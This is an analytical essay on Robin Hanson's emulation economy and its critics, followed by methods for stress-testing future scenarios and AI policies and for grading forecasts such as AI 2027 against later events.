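A firm that can spread the cost of training one lawyer over thousands of copies can also afford to train several and copy only the best. Suppose again that training a lawyer costs 1 million dollars, and that the firm runs 10,000 copies for a year at 10,000 dollars each. Training ten lawyers instead of one, each by a different method, adds 900 dollars to the cost of each copy. The firm gains if the best of the ten gets at least 9 percent more done than the average. With only 100 copies, the extra cost would be 90,000 dollars each, so the firm would train only one lawyer. Hanson concludes that employers will want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary little.

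Short-lived copies save money because nobody pays for their rest. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that a firm could save a worker's mind when she is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The firm loses whatever the copy learned. That hardly matters if the copy spent an hour checking a standard clause, but a copy that has negotiated with a difficult client for a week knows things that a fresh one doesn't.

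Larger projects could use several layers of copies. In Hanson's example, a software developer plans a large program and then splits into one copy for each part. Each copy plans her part and splits again. Most copies end as they finish their work, until one is left to test the whole system. Every copy remembers making the plan she is carrying out.

The saving in hardware follows from general economics, but the copies' willingness to end doesn't. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, identifies "a huge potential source of conflict" here, since each copy would be a fully aware person. It adds that a copy with only enough energy and computing time for one task would have little scope to rebel. Hanson relies on selection to favour people who don't mind ending. That may work, but an employer would need to know that it does before giving such copies important work.

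Copying individuals would also disrupt their friendships and marriages. If a firm makes five copies of a lawyer and three of her husband, two of the lawyers will have no husband. Hanson's solution is to copy a whole team of perhaps a hundred or a thousand, including its friends and couples, and to end or retire it together. Copying a team also has an economic benefit, because the firm doesn't have to wait for new colleagues to learn each other's habits.

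Members of such a team could learn from other copies of the team. In *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson suggests that a couple might want to know how many marriages between other copies of them have lasted and what those couples have fought about. Teams might watch the same films and eat the same dinners so that their experiences stay relevant to each other. But exact copies living identical lives would have nothing to tell each other.

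Emulations' adjustable speed would change how firms are managed. Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels hold 21 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with each other. One emulation running 21 times as fast could replace them all for about the same hardware cost, and her subordinates could speed up briefly to meet with her. Hanson therefore expects larger and better coordinated firms. However, the firm would rely on one person's judgement instead of 21 people's, and she would need replacing sooner. Hanson thinks minds become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and she would live through two centuries in less than ten years of her staff's time.

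### Clans, long hours and religion

Hanson expects the members of a clan, all copies of one scanned person, to trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do now. They would therefore borrow money, negotiate wages and take part in politics as a group, and the law would hold the group responsible for each member.

The closest human evidence about copies comes from twins. Psychiatric Times reports that identical twins are more alike than any other pair of people on all measured traits, and that even twins raised apart are strikingly similar. Another article in Psychiatric Times calls identical twins the best biological analogue available for predicting the psychology of clones. Copies would be even more alike at first, because they would share every memory up to the moment of copying. But they might still not trust each other. Two copies of a lawyer, for example, would compete for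 the same jobs, and only one of them would have the original's house and husband. Twin studies are also about pairs, while a clan might have billions of members, most of whom would never meet.

The case for shared liability among copies is stronger than the case for trust among them, because it assumes only that they respond to incentives in the ordinary way. A copy that ends after an hour can't pay a fine, so somebody else has to be liable for the damage it causes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the same problem for identical AI agents. If the law fines the whole clan, the surviving members have a reason to watch each other, even if they aren't fond of each other.

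Hanson later used the decline of the extended family to argue for weaker clans. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he writes that strong family clans encouraged nepotism and discouraged people from moving to new jobs and cities, and that industrial societies gave up the extra cooperation for flexibility. He expects societies of emulations to be similarly wary of clans that cooperate too closely. The comparison with twins suggests strong clans instead, and theory doesn't show which comparison is the better guide.

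In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Some concentration follows from economics, since an employer who can copy anybody will copy the best. The number is a guess, and Hanson said 300 people in his 2012 talk and "the best few hundred humans" to Klein. He compares clans to products, most of which come from a few suppliers. But brands and patents help big suppliers keep their position, and a clan might have no equivalent. The number matters because Hanson expects emulations to live a little like hunter-gatherers, among people they all know. An emulation who had never met a particular copy of George would still know what George is like. She could plausibly know 1,000 clans this way, but she couldn't know 100,000.

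Hanson suggests a working day of about 12 subjective hours, partly for economic reasons. If an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run, each working hour costs $3.42 in an eight-hour day and $2.28 in a twelve-hour day, so an emulation that works the longer day can charge a third less per hour. This assumes that the last four hours are as productive as the first eight, which depends on how a human brain tires. As evidence that people can live this way, Hanson compares emulations to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. But those people work hard for wealth, power or fame, while most emulations would do so for little more than the rent on their hardware.

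His prediction of greater religiosity has the weakest support. He argues that religious people today tend to be more productive and that poorer societies tend to be more religious, but neither reason applies easily to emulations. Employers would scan a few exceptional people, and a population average doesn't show how religious those few would be. Emulations would have little money but would never go hungry or fall ill, so if people in poor societies turn to religion because their lives are dangerous, emulations would lack that reason. Churches would also face new questions, such as whether a copy shares the sins of its original.

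Hanson fits religion into a wider claim that poorer people have more conservative values. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, because rich people are more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. This complicates any attempt to infer a whole culture from low wages, since attitudes to family might move one way and attitudes to markets the other.

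Caplan's larger objection is to Hanson's analogies between humans and emulations. Hanson often reasons that because emulations are copies of humans, they will do what humans do in the same situation. But Hanson also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, and Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". On Econlib, Caplan called talk of emulations' love lives and religion silly.

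He is right that an analogy with typical humans proves little about people selected so extremely. But Hanson also reasons from selection, and he expects it to favour people who are gritty, extraverted and agreeable as well as hard-working. If Hanson is right, emulations keep a personality but still differ from most people. Both men are guessing what will make someone productive in jobs that don't exist yet, so conclusions about religion or romance need much more caution than conclusions about distance.

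### One superorganism or many clans

Shulman reached a more extreme picture than Hanson's by asking what happens if the copies in a clan all want the same thing. He calls such a group a superorganism. Its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims, rather as a cell or a worker ant does. He argues for it in four steps:

1. Copies who accept deletion are more productive, because their group can always use fresh workers and can discard failed experiments in training.
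2. The group can also make its workers loyal. It tests one saved mind exhaustively, copies it, and deletes each copy before experience changes its values.
3. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage lets such a group outbid everyone else for computers.
4. A country that forbids superorganisms falls behind countries that allow them, because economies double within weeks.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attackers. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses using captured resources, so it might be willing to strike first.

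The claim that copies would be willing to be deleted still depends on evidence from humans. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the machine leaves one exact copy, while a deleted copy leaves siblings who lack her latest memories. Shulman also points out that some soldiers will die for their country. Neither example shows that someone would accept deletion every day, but a clan needs only one such person to start from.

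Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain, because successful species and organisations enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it in large ones. Restarting every worker from the same saved mind also throws away what each has learned, and a copy who is best on average at a hundred jobs may be worse at each than a specialist. He thinks property and contracts provide most of the same benefits. A copy can agree before she exists that she will end when she can no longer pay for her hardware, and she can keep that agreement even if she feels no loyalty to her clan. Society would need property law anyway, to stop one clan from stealing another's copies.

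Hanson's clans and Shulman's superorganisms both consist of very many copies who accept short lives. But the members of Hanson's clans keep their own interests, and many clans go on competing with each other. Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market and perhaps combine into a single world authority. Joint teams of copies from each side could inspect everyone for treaty violations, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from taking secrets back to their own side.

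Hanson's objection is convincing for jobs that take years to learn, which may make up most of an economy, but less so for guards, soldiers and inspectors, whose tasks can be short and repetitive. A ruler could staff an army and a police force with resettable copies of one loyal person while everybody else worked under ordinary contracts. That would be enough to create much of the political danger Shulman describes, including a permanent dictatorship, even if superorganisms never took over the economy.

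### Votes and institutions

If every copy had one vote, a clan could buy an election by making copies. At 10,000 dollars a year, a copy costs about 27 dollars a day to run. In a city with a million voters, a clan could add a million votes on election day for 27 million dollars. Running the copies at a thousandth of human speed would cut the total to about 27,000 dollars. Each copy would cost less than three cents that day and experience about 86 seconds, long enough to mark a ballot.

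*Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, includes several proposed fixes. One is to split a person's vote with her copy, so that copying never adds votes. But all the descendants of one scanned person would share a single vote, so trillions of emulations in 1,000 clans would have 1,000 votes, while humans would have billions. Another proposal is to make new copies wait to vote, as children do. A year's wait would raise the price of a vote to 10,000 dollars at human speed. It would also exclude the short-lived copies who do most of the work, and a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience that year as a millennium.

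Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed could work. A thousand copies at a thousandth of human speed would have the same total weight as one copy at human speed, so a clan would gain nothing by dividing its hardware among more minds. Officials would have to measure each mind's speed and average it over a long period, or clans would speed up on election day. They would also need to check that each program was a mind and that nobody had registered it twice. Hanson acknowledges that this takes "intrusive monitoring". Even with perfect monitoring, votes would be proportional to spending on hardware, and one participant in the discussion objected that this means more power for the rich. Humans would have little say, since eight million emulations at 1,000 times human speed would have the same voting weight as eight billion people.

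He also thinks strong rulers would be more practical than they are now. They could run faster than their rivals and fill trusted posts with their own copies. They could also reassure a sceptical public without revealing secrets. A ruler and a doubtful citizen would each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer. The ruler's copy would show the secret evidence to the citizen's copy, which would send out a single yes or no, and then both copies would end. The citizen would learn whether the evidence would have convinced him, provided he trusted the computer.

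Hanson also expects competition to bring in new institutions, including prediction markets and combinatorial auctions. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on packages. A firm might offer 100 dollars for computer space, cooling and a fast connection together, and nothing for any of them alone. This suits a crowded city, where each of these is useless without the others. Baum complains that Hanson's own tastes shaped the scenario, and this complaint applies to both institutions. Hanson is right that competition rewards better ways of making decisions, but that doesn't show that these two are better. Firms already compete today, and few of them use prediction markets to run the business, so Hanson needs a further argument that emulations would remove whatever stands in the way.

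## Testing a scenario and the policies drawn from it

An analyst can find many of a scenario's mistakes long before events confirm or refute it. Its conclusions may contradict each other, the people in it may act against their own interests for no reason, or a small change in one assumption may reverse the result. Policies based on the scenario can fail in the same ways, and they also need an argument that their results would be good.

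### Conclusions that can't both hold

To test consistency, the analyst writes the conclusions as a list of short claims, with numbers where possible, and compares them in pairs. The scenario fails if any two claims can't both be true. Twenty claims make 190 pairs, so it helps to start with pairs about the same people or resource.

Many pairs of claims that look contradictory are compatible. Hanson writes that most emulations are copies that end after a short task, and also that most are subjectively 50 or older. Both can be true, because a copy made this morning can remember the fifty years before it. He also describes emulations as poor but gives them spectacular virtual homes. On his blog, Bayesian Investor, McCluskey suggests that one could just as plausibly call them rich people with high living expenses, and he doubts that any objective measure could settle which description is right.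 An analyst can avoid the problem by replacing "poor" with a claim that has one meaning, such as "emulations have little left after paying for hardware".

Other pairs of claims are consistent only under a condition, which the author should state. In Hanson's scenario, each clan of emulations negotiates pay as a group, but his wage argument assumes that emulations haven't organised to avoid competition. Both claims can hold in any trade that at least two clans can do, because those clans can compete with each other. Rare specialities may not meet that condition.

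Calculating a scenario's consequences can expose a conflict that is hard to see in words. Hanson's summary of the book suggests that the economy will double in less than a month and that the era will last a year or two. Doubling every month for two years would multiply output about 17 million times. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and Earth receives nearly 9,000 times that much power from sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output, the economy would need all of that sunlight after 13 months. Nuclear power on the same scale would heat the planet by more than 50°C. Hanson also expects fast minds to find space travel too slow to be attractive.

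The scenario is still possible if each unit of energy comes to support about 2,000 times as much output, and Hanson does assume computers that need far less energy. But if output doubled every two weeks for two years, each unit of energy would have to support about 500 billion times as much. So the doubling time probably can't be two weeks if the era lasts two years.

Claims can also conflict in their timing. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, gives an example in its 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that the pause depended on technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. It then added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story.

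### Whether anyone could do better

An equilibrium test starts with a list of actors, including easily forgotten ones such as lenders, thieves and foreign governments. For each actor, the analyst writes down what it gets in the scenario, what else it could do, and what it would get by doing that instead. The scenario fails the test if any actor gives up a gain for no stated reason.

In 1994, Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse anyone from a clan with a member who had deliberately defaulted. Suppose a clan has a million reliable lawyers and one defaulter. A lender who ignores the boycott gains a million customers, so the boycott will collapse unless one default is a sign of more to come. It might be, since copies think alike. Hanson also suggested lending to the clan as a whole, which is easier to sustain because the clan loses money when a member defaults and the lender doesn't need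 its rivals' help.

The AI Futures Project recommends asking "Is the world in equilibrium?" at each step of a story. It accepts that people sometimes miss opportunities through ignorance or failure to coordinate, but it wants writers to explain each case. One reader objected that the question is of little use for governments that act from ego or whim, citing recent American tariffs. The objection is a good reason to be careful about a government's motives, but an analyst can still write "the president acts from pride" as an assumption and see what changes without it.

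A single author tends to give every actor the move that suits the story, so some groups assign the actors to different people. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research institute RAND, describes six runs of a role-play exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support, and had to advise the president on a response. The AI Futures Project uses similar exercises because players who follow their roles' incentives produce stories that are roughly in equilibrium. Playing the role of emulations is harder because nobody knows from experience how a clan of a million copies would behave.

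### Changing one assumption at a time

In a sensitivity test, the analyst changes one assumption, reworks all the later steps, and restores the original value before changing the next assumption. If a small and plausible change reverses a conclusion, the analyst shouldn't present that conclusion as secure.

Some conclusions barely change when a scenario's assumptions do. In 1998 Hanson argued that if the population of copies can grow fast enough, the outcome doesn't depend on exactly how fast. Suppose lawyers' fees reach their lowest level once the number of lawyers has grown twentyfold. This takes a little over four months if copies double every month and a little over four years if they double every year, but fees end up at the same level. However, the number of copies must grow faster than the demand for their work. If demand also doubled every year, copies that doubled every year would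 never catch up, and fees wouldn't fall.

Near the end of *The Age of Em*, Hanson briefly discusses variations on his scenario, including smaller cities, merged minds and laws that restrict copying. In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg proposes a harder exercise. He would first try plausible changes to see how robust the scenario is, then look for the smallest change that radically alters the outcome.

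In the earlier example with 10,000 copies of one trained lawyer, the wage was 10,100 dollars, so a human lawyer who needs 20,000 dollars a year can't live on it. An analyst could, for example, try to overturn that conclusion.

| Assumption | Original value | Value that raises the wage to 20,000 dollars | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and running costs | 10,000 dollars | 19,900 dollars | About double |
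| Cost of training one lawyer | 1 million dollars | 100 million dollars | 100 times as much |
| Copies of each trained lawyer | 10,000 | 100 | One hundredth |
| Premium to attract a second clan | None | 9,900 dollars | Almost as much as the hardware |
| Law on copying | No limit | A limit that keeps fees at 20,000 dollars | One law |

Of the numbers, hardware cost needs the smallest proportional change to alter the result. But if computer prices halve every two years, doubling the cost would delay the result by only two years. A law could last much longer, so it deserves closer study.

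Changing assumptions one at a time can miss the effect of changing them together. If hardware costs rise to 15,000 dollars, the wage is 15,100. If hardware stays at 10,000 but each lawyer has only 200 copies, the wage is 15,000. Neither change alone saves the human lawyer, but together they raise the wage to 20,000.

The smallest change in assumptions that would overturn the book's social details may be a change in who gets copied. Hanson asked how accurate he had been compared with tenured social science professors given the same task. On Econlib, Caplan put him at about the 20th percentile, because most of the details depend on whom firms would copy, and no standard theory predicts that. Caplan also complained there that the whole analysis tacitly assumes emulations are as human as anyone else. Analysts can't vary assumptions they haven't noticed, so it helps to have a hostile reader look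 for them.

Sandberg asks what it would take to make lives precious in a world where copies routinely end. It might take only a small change. If an emulation costs 10,000 dollars a year at human speed, and cost falls in proportion to speed, a copy retired to a millionth of that speed would cost one cent a year. Suppose a worker uses 4,000 copies a year for one hour each. Keeping them all would cost 40 dollars a year, and each further year's copies would add another 40. A custom against ending anyone would therefore cost employers little, although a retired copy would need 114 years to experience one hour.

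### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

If a scenario has twenty independent details, each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them are true is 12 percent. Adding another such detail lowers that chance to 11 percent, however well the detail fits the story.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the conjunction fallacy, found it even among experts. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break plus an invasion can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break and made it easier to picture.

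Kahneman and Tversky also described the simulation heuristic, a tendency to judge events likely when they are easy to imagine. The AI Futures Project warns that this tendency can mislead scenario writers, because they can picture the future they have written more easily than any other.

Readers can also mistake a scenario's dates for firm forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In November 2025 they added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. For example, 2027 could have a 20 percent chance while every other year has less.

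The 12 percent figure assumes that the details are independent. If all twenty depend on cheap copying and little else, they will tend to be true or false together, and the chance that all hold could be close to 90 percent. Even for independent details, the figure applies only to a conclusion that needs all twenty. If each detail instead supports its own conclusion, about eighteen of the twenty conclusions should be right, with a 96 percent chance that at least sixteen are.

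A reader can check for stacking by listing the uncertain steps behind a conclusion and multiplying their probabilities, allowing for steps that are related. Hanson's prediction that emulations will be religious depends on four steps: their minds stay human, their wages fall, low wages make people more religious, and employers don't select against religion. If each step has an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. This argument therefore doesn't justify much confidence in the prediction, though emulations might be religious for some other reason.

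In *Anticipating futures*, Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) advise people who write about the future to separate what is known, what is probable, what rests on judgement and what is speculation. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* could separate these more clearly. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander agrees that Hanson isn't explicitly overconfident but finds the level of detail strange, including two pages on future swear words. He adds that Hanson's tone hardly changes between discussing cooling pipes and romance, which makes it hard to tell which claims Hanson would bet on.

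### What it would take to check Hanson's figures

Hanson defends the detail by arguing that a scenario can be useful in many similar futures, even if the exact scenario has less than one chance in a thousand of happening. Counting those similar futures, he estimates that his scenario usefully informs at least 30 percent of situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent in any case.

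If both percentages are at their minimum values and the book is useless when his assumptions fail, the assumptions need a one-in-three chance of being true, because a third of 30 percent is 10 percent. If they have only a 10 percent chance, the book must also be useful in about 8 percent of situations in worlds where they fail to reach 10 percent overall. Trained AI is now so far ahead of brain emulation that most of the 10 percent probably has to come from such worlds.

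To check either figure, researchers would have to define a "situation" and choose a sample in advance, because it is easy to remember only the cases that fit. They would also need a comparison to judge what counts as "usefully informed". They could collect 100 questions that firms and officials face about digital workers, give some forecasters the relevant chapters and others an ordinary economics textbook, and later compare their answers. A question should count in Hanson's favour only if his readers did better by more than chance would explain, and against him if the book misled them. Researchers could start testing the 10 percent figure with today's AI agents, but they can't test the 30 percent figure unless his key assumptions come true.

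### Writing the story in which a policy works

A weak policy can sound good as long as nobody describes how it would work. The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. If the policy's supporters can't write such a story, the policy is probably flawed.

Some proposals are only slogans. Someone calling for democratic, multinational development of AGI may not have thought about which countries would take part or what they would vote on. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but AGI could also do many of the jobs that workers would retrain for. Supporters of beating China to AGI have to explain what the United States would do with its lead. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks whether the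 country would sabotage Chinese computers, threaten air strikes or simply enjoy a year of fast growth before China caught up.

A policy can also ignore incentives, as when an international safety agreement doesn't account for countries looking for ways out of it. Or it may miss the main problem. The essay describes a scenario in which one AI company leads another by only two months and doesn't know whether its newest system shares its goals. A law that makes developers pay for harm would do little about that race. The essay adds that such a law could still help in other scenarios or as part of a larger plan.

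They also admit that the method has drawbacks. A story has to follow one path, so it doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of or which details the policy depends on, and critics may argue about trivia. It takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing it can also make people more confident about parts they still don't understand. The authors think the biggest risk may be relying too heavily on one future, so they want policies that would also work in others.

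Other groups address this risk by testing policies against several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* assesses twenty policy options against five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. The British government designed its own five scenarios, in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, to test policies, and it expects the real future to combine elements of each.

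In July 2026, the group behind scenario scrutiny applied the method to its own proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the agreement and doesn't predict that it will happen, but it does predict the agreement's effects.

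This distinction affects the equilibrium test. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the story assumes America is wise, while its rivals must behave believably. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the story never considers an American government that takes over the AI companies, although it would have strong political reasons to do so. The objection matters because a plan that works only if one government chooses well needs a separate explanation of why it would.

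Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that rival plans may contain hidden contradictions because nobody has worked them out in similar depth. He also wants variants of Plan A that change one assumption. *Additional research for Plan A* describes Tom Davidson's objection that the plan builds up "dry tinder", a large stock of computers that countries could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. One variant could therefore limit computing power more strictly and algorithms less.

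### A limit on copying lawyers

Suppose a government wants to protect lawyers from falling wages. It limits the number of copies working as lawyers so that each lawyer earns 60,000 dollars a year, although a copy costs only 10,000 to run. Explaining how this simple-sounding policy would work soon becomes complicated.

Every illicit copy can earn 50,000 dollars a year more than it costs. A million of them would bring in 50 billion dollars, provided the market can absorb them without a big fall in fees. If an illicit copy instead works for 35,000 dollars, the owner makes 25,000 and the client saves 25,000, so neither has much reason to report the other.

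Inspectors would have to find these copies by looking for the computers that run them. Inspecting contracts won't help much, because a licensed lawyer could sign work that an illicit copy drafted. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. If half of the 10,000 dollars buys electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each copy uses nearly 6 kilowatts, and a million use nearly 6 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Inspectors would notice that much power use at a single site, but they might not notice a hundred copies in an ordinary factory.

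Penalties would also have to be severe. If inspectors catch 5 percent of illicit copies each year, an owner who cares only about profit will keep running them unless the fine is at least 1 million dollars per copy. Smaller hardware would make detection harder, especially if people could carry copies of themselves on their belts, as Broderick imagined in his exchange with Hanson.

A limit in one country also gives other countries an opportunity. If one of them allows a million copies to sell legal work abroad for just under 60,000 dollars a year each, and takes half the profit in tax, it collects about 25 billion dollars a year. The first country must then either let its own legal fees fall or block foreign legal work, which requires monitoring data that crosses its borders. Hanson wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban would only delay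 emulation until some country developed it. He added that people might use cryptography to hide copies even from a world government.

Controls on AI chips show how hard enforcement can be. American rules already require exporters to trace buyers down the supply chain, but C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that gaps in enforcement remain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict AI training. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

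Plan A gives more detail about who would do the enforcing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did, and the hardware for this would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The planners estimate that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

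The technology for this isn't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Checking what declared computers are doing is a separate problem. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that, with extra measures, auditors could keep the error in companies' accounts of their computer use to about 6 percent, even if the companies were under strong pressure to cheat.

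A treaty about the largest AI projects can work even if a little hardware stays hidden, but the same gap could ruin a limit on the number of workers meant to keep wages up. Suppose the world's hardware can run 100 million copies and 1.5 percent of it stays hidden, enough for 1.5 million illicit copies. Spread across every trade, they would hardly affect wages, but their owners will choose the trades where pay is furthest above the cost of running a copy. If the law allows only a million lawyers, the hidden copies could more than double the number of lawyers.

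The limit might also protect the wrong people. If clans or investors own the licences, they can charge a copy almost 50,000 dollars a year for permission to work, leaving her little better off than without the law. A human lawyer benefits only if there is still work for her at 60,000 dollars. A story in which the limit works can be believable, but only if copies need large computers, every country able to make those computers joins, and the licences go to the people the government wants to help.

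Taxing copies, Hanson's alternative, leaves less to gain from cheating. With a yearly tax of 5,000 dollars per copy, legal copies would work for about 15,000 dollars, so an illicit copy would gain only the 5,000 dollars it avoided in tax. Ten million taxed copies would raise 50 billion dollars a year, which the government could give to lawyers who had lost their jobs. But fees would still fall far below 60,000 dollars, so the tax could replace lawyers' income but would not save their jobs.

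### Deriving an outcome and endorsing it

Hanson would prefer emulation to arrive sooner. Baum quotes the proposal in Hanson's book to subsidise related technologies "to speed the arrival of this transition", and to fund measures that make it smoother, more equal or more transparent.

In 1994, Hanson argued that if politics delayed emulation, the eventual change would be more unequal and more sudden. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so when emulation arrived, the first few people scanned could run many fast copies at once and might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. He thought the suddenness could also increase the risk of military and social instability.

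In the book, Hanson recommends speeding up work on models of brain cells. Emulation needs cheap computers, good brain scans and accurate cell models, and how the change begins depends on which is ready last. If computers come last, people can see the change coming and many can take part, but if cell models come last, it could come as a surprise and start with only a few participants. By the same reasoning, a subsidy for computers could do harm, because it would make them less likely to come last.

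Baum objects that Hanson's book never considers in any detail whether creating emulations would be good. He finds the position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous", especially since humans might lose both their jobs and their wealth. This is slightly unfair, because Hanson argues in a chapter on evaluation that the world he describes does well if judged by how many of its inhabitants find their lives worth living. But that argument depends on premises that his economic analysis can't establish, for example that creating more happy people makes the world better and that their happiness can outweigh what existing people lose.

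The 1994 argument for speed doesn't depend on these premises. Somebody who dislikes the whole scenario could accept it if she thinks emulation is coming anyway and would be worse if it came later. Whether she should favor speed depends on what else would happen during a delay. Governments could use the time to protect property and write laws about copies, and workers could use it to buy shares. Hanson wants people to own a wider range of assets before the change, so by his own reasoning a delay has some value.

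An equilibrium can also be bad for the people in it. Hal Finney, a programmer, raised this with Hanson on a mailing list in 2000. Each emulation may have good reasons to make a copy, but every copy lowers the others' wages, so they can all end up worse off. Hanson drew on the economics of population to reply that such competition causes no net loss to others. Suppose ten lawyers earn $50,000 each, and an eleventh brings their pay down to $48,000. The ten lose $20,000 between them, but their clients save the same amount.

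Hanson concluded that if society allows emulations, there is some redistribution that would make every creature better off. This means the winners could compensate the losers, but the ten lawyers stay worse off unless somebody pays them. He had written in 1994 that political systems have often failed to find such deals and could well fail again.

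## Grading a scenario against events

Once some of a scenario's dates have passed, an analyst can compare its claims for those dates with what happened. This is easiest with recent AI scenarios, because many of their claims can be checked within months. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and has graded several times since.

### How to grade

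The grader starts by listing the scenario's dated claims, such as "Software will draft 40 percent of contracts by the end of 2028." The grader leaves out claims like "Software will draft many contracts," because nobody could say when they had failed.

The grader should next write down a scoring rule, before looking at any results. The rule should specify which data will settle each claim, how much each claim counts, and what to do if the data stop being available. For example, forecasters in a survey that Epoch AI analysed gave odds on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category during the year, so nobody could score the question.

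The grading rule can include odds. For each of five kinds of task, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names an easier task and a harder one, and gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing the harder one. If these odds are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, so readers know in advance what result would support the forecast.

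A scenario's numbers and narrative should be graded separately, because anyone can look up a company's revenue, but whether AI agents have "struggled" to find users is a matter of judgement, and a sympathetic judge can mark almost any such claim correct. Claims that were already true when the scenario was published also deserve no credit as predictions. For example, *AI 2027* correctly describes how companies train AI to follow a written list of rules, but they were already doing so by then.

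The grader should also measure pace. Suppose a scenario predicts that software will draft 40 percent of contracts after 24 months, and it takes 32. The claim is false, but adoption moved at 75 percent of the predicted pace, which is more useful to know than that the claim failed.

### The first grading of *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, but they judged most of the narrative claims to be on schedule.

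The scenario was clearly wrong about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. In the scenario, the top score rose from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual top score was 74.5 percent, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The revenue forecast was about right, with the leading company earning at a rate of 18 billion dollars a year in the scenario and OpenAI reaching about 20 billion in reality. OpenAI's valuation reached 500 billion dollars as predicted, but in October 2025 instead of June.

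The 65 percent is an average of category scores. Averaging the 15 numerical predictions individually gives 75 percent. Seven of them are about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule, and the AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because it doesn't think computing power should make up nearly half the grade. For example, if the seven computing predictions all scored 100 percent and the other eight, two in each of four categories, all scored 50 percent, the average would be 73 percent across predictions but 60 percent across categories.

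This choice changes the resulting forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after the story begins. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it becomes August 2027 to November 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their own range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

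It isn't always clear what the scenario predicted, either. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. By this measure, AI was improving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The second figure is the right one for grading the published forecast, and the first is better for deciding whether to keep using the model.

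The biggest dispute was over how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the speed-up was only 17 percent of the prediction and that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected less important things. Kokotajlo replied that he and Lifland had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. He said the speed-up was lower throughout but was growing at about the rate they had expected.

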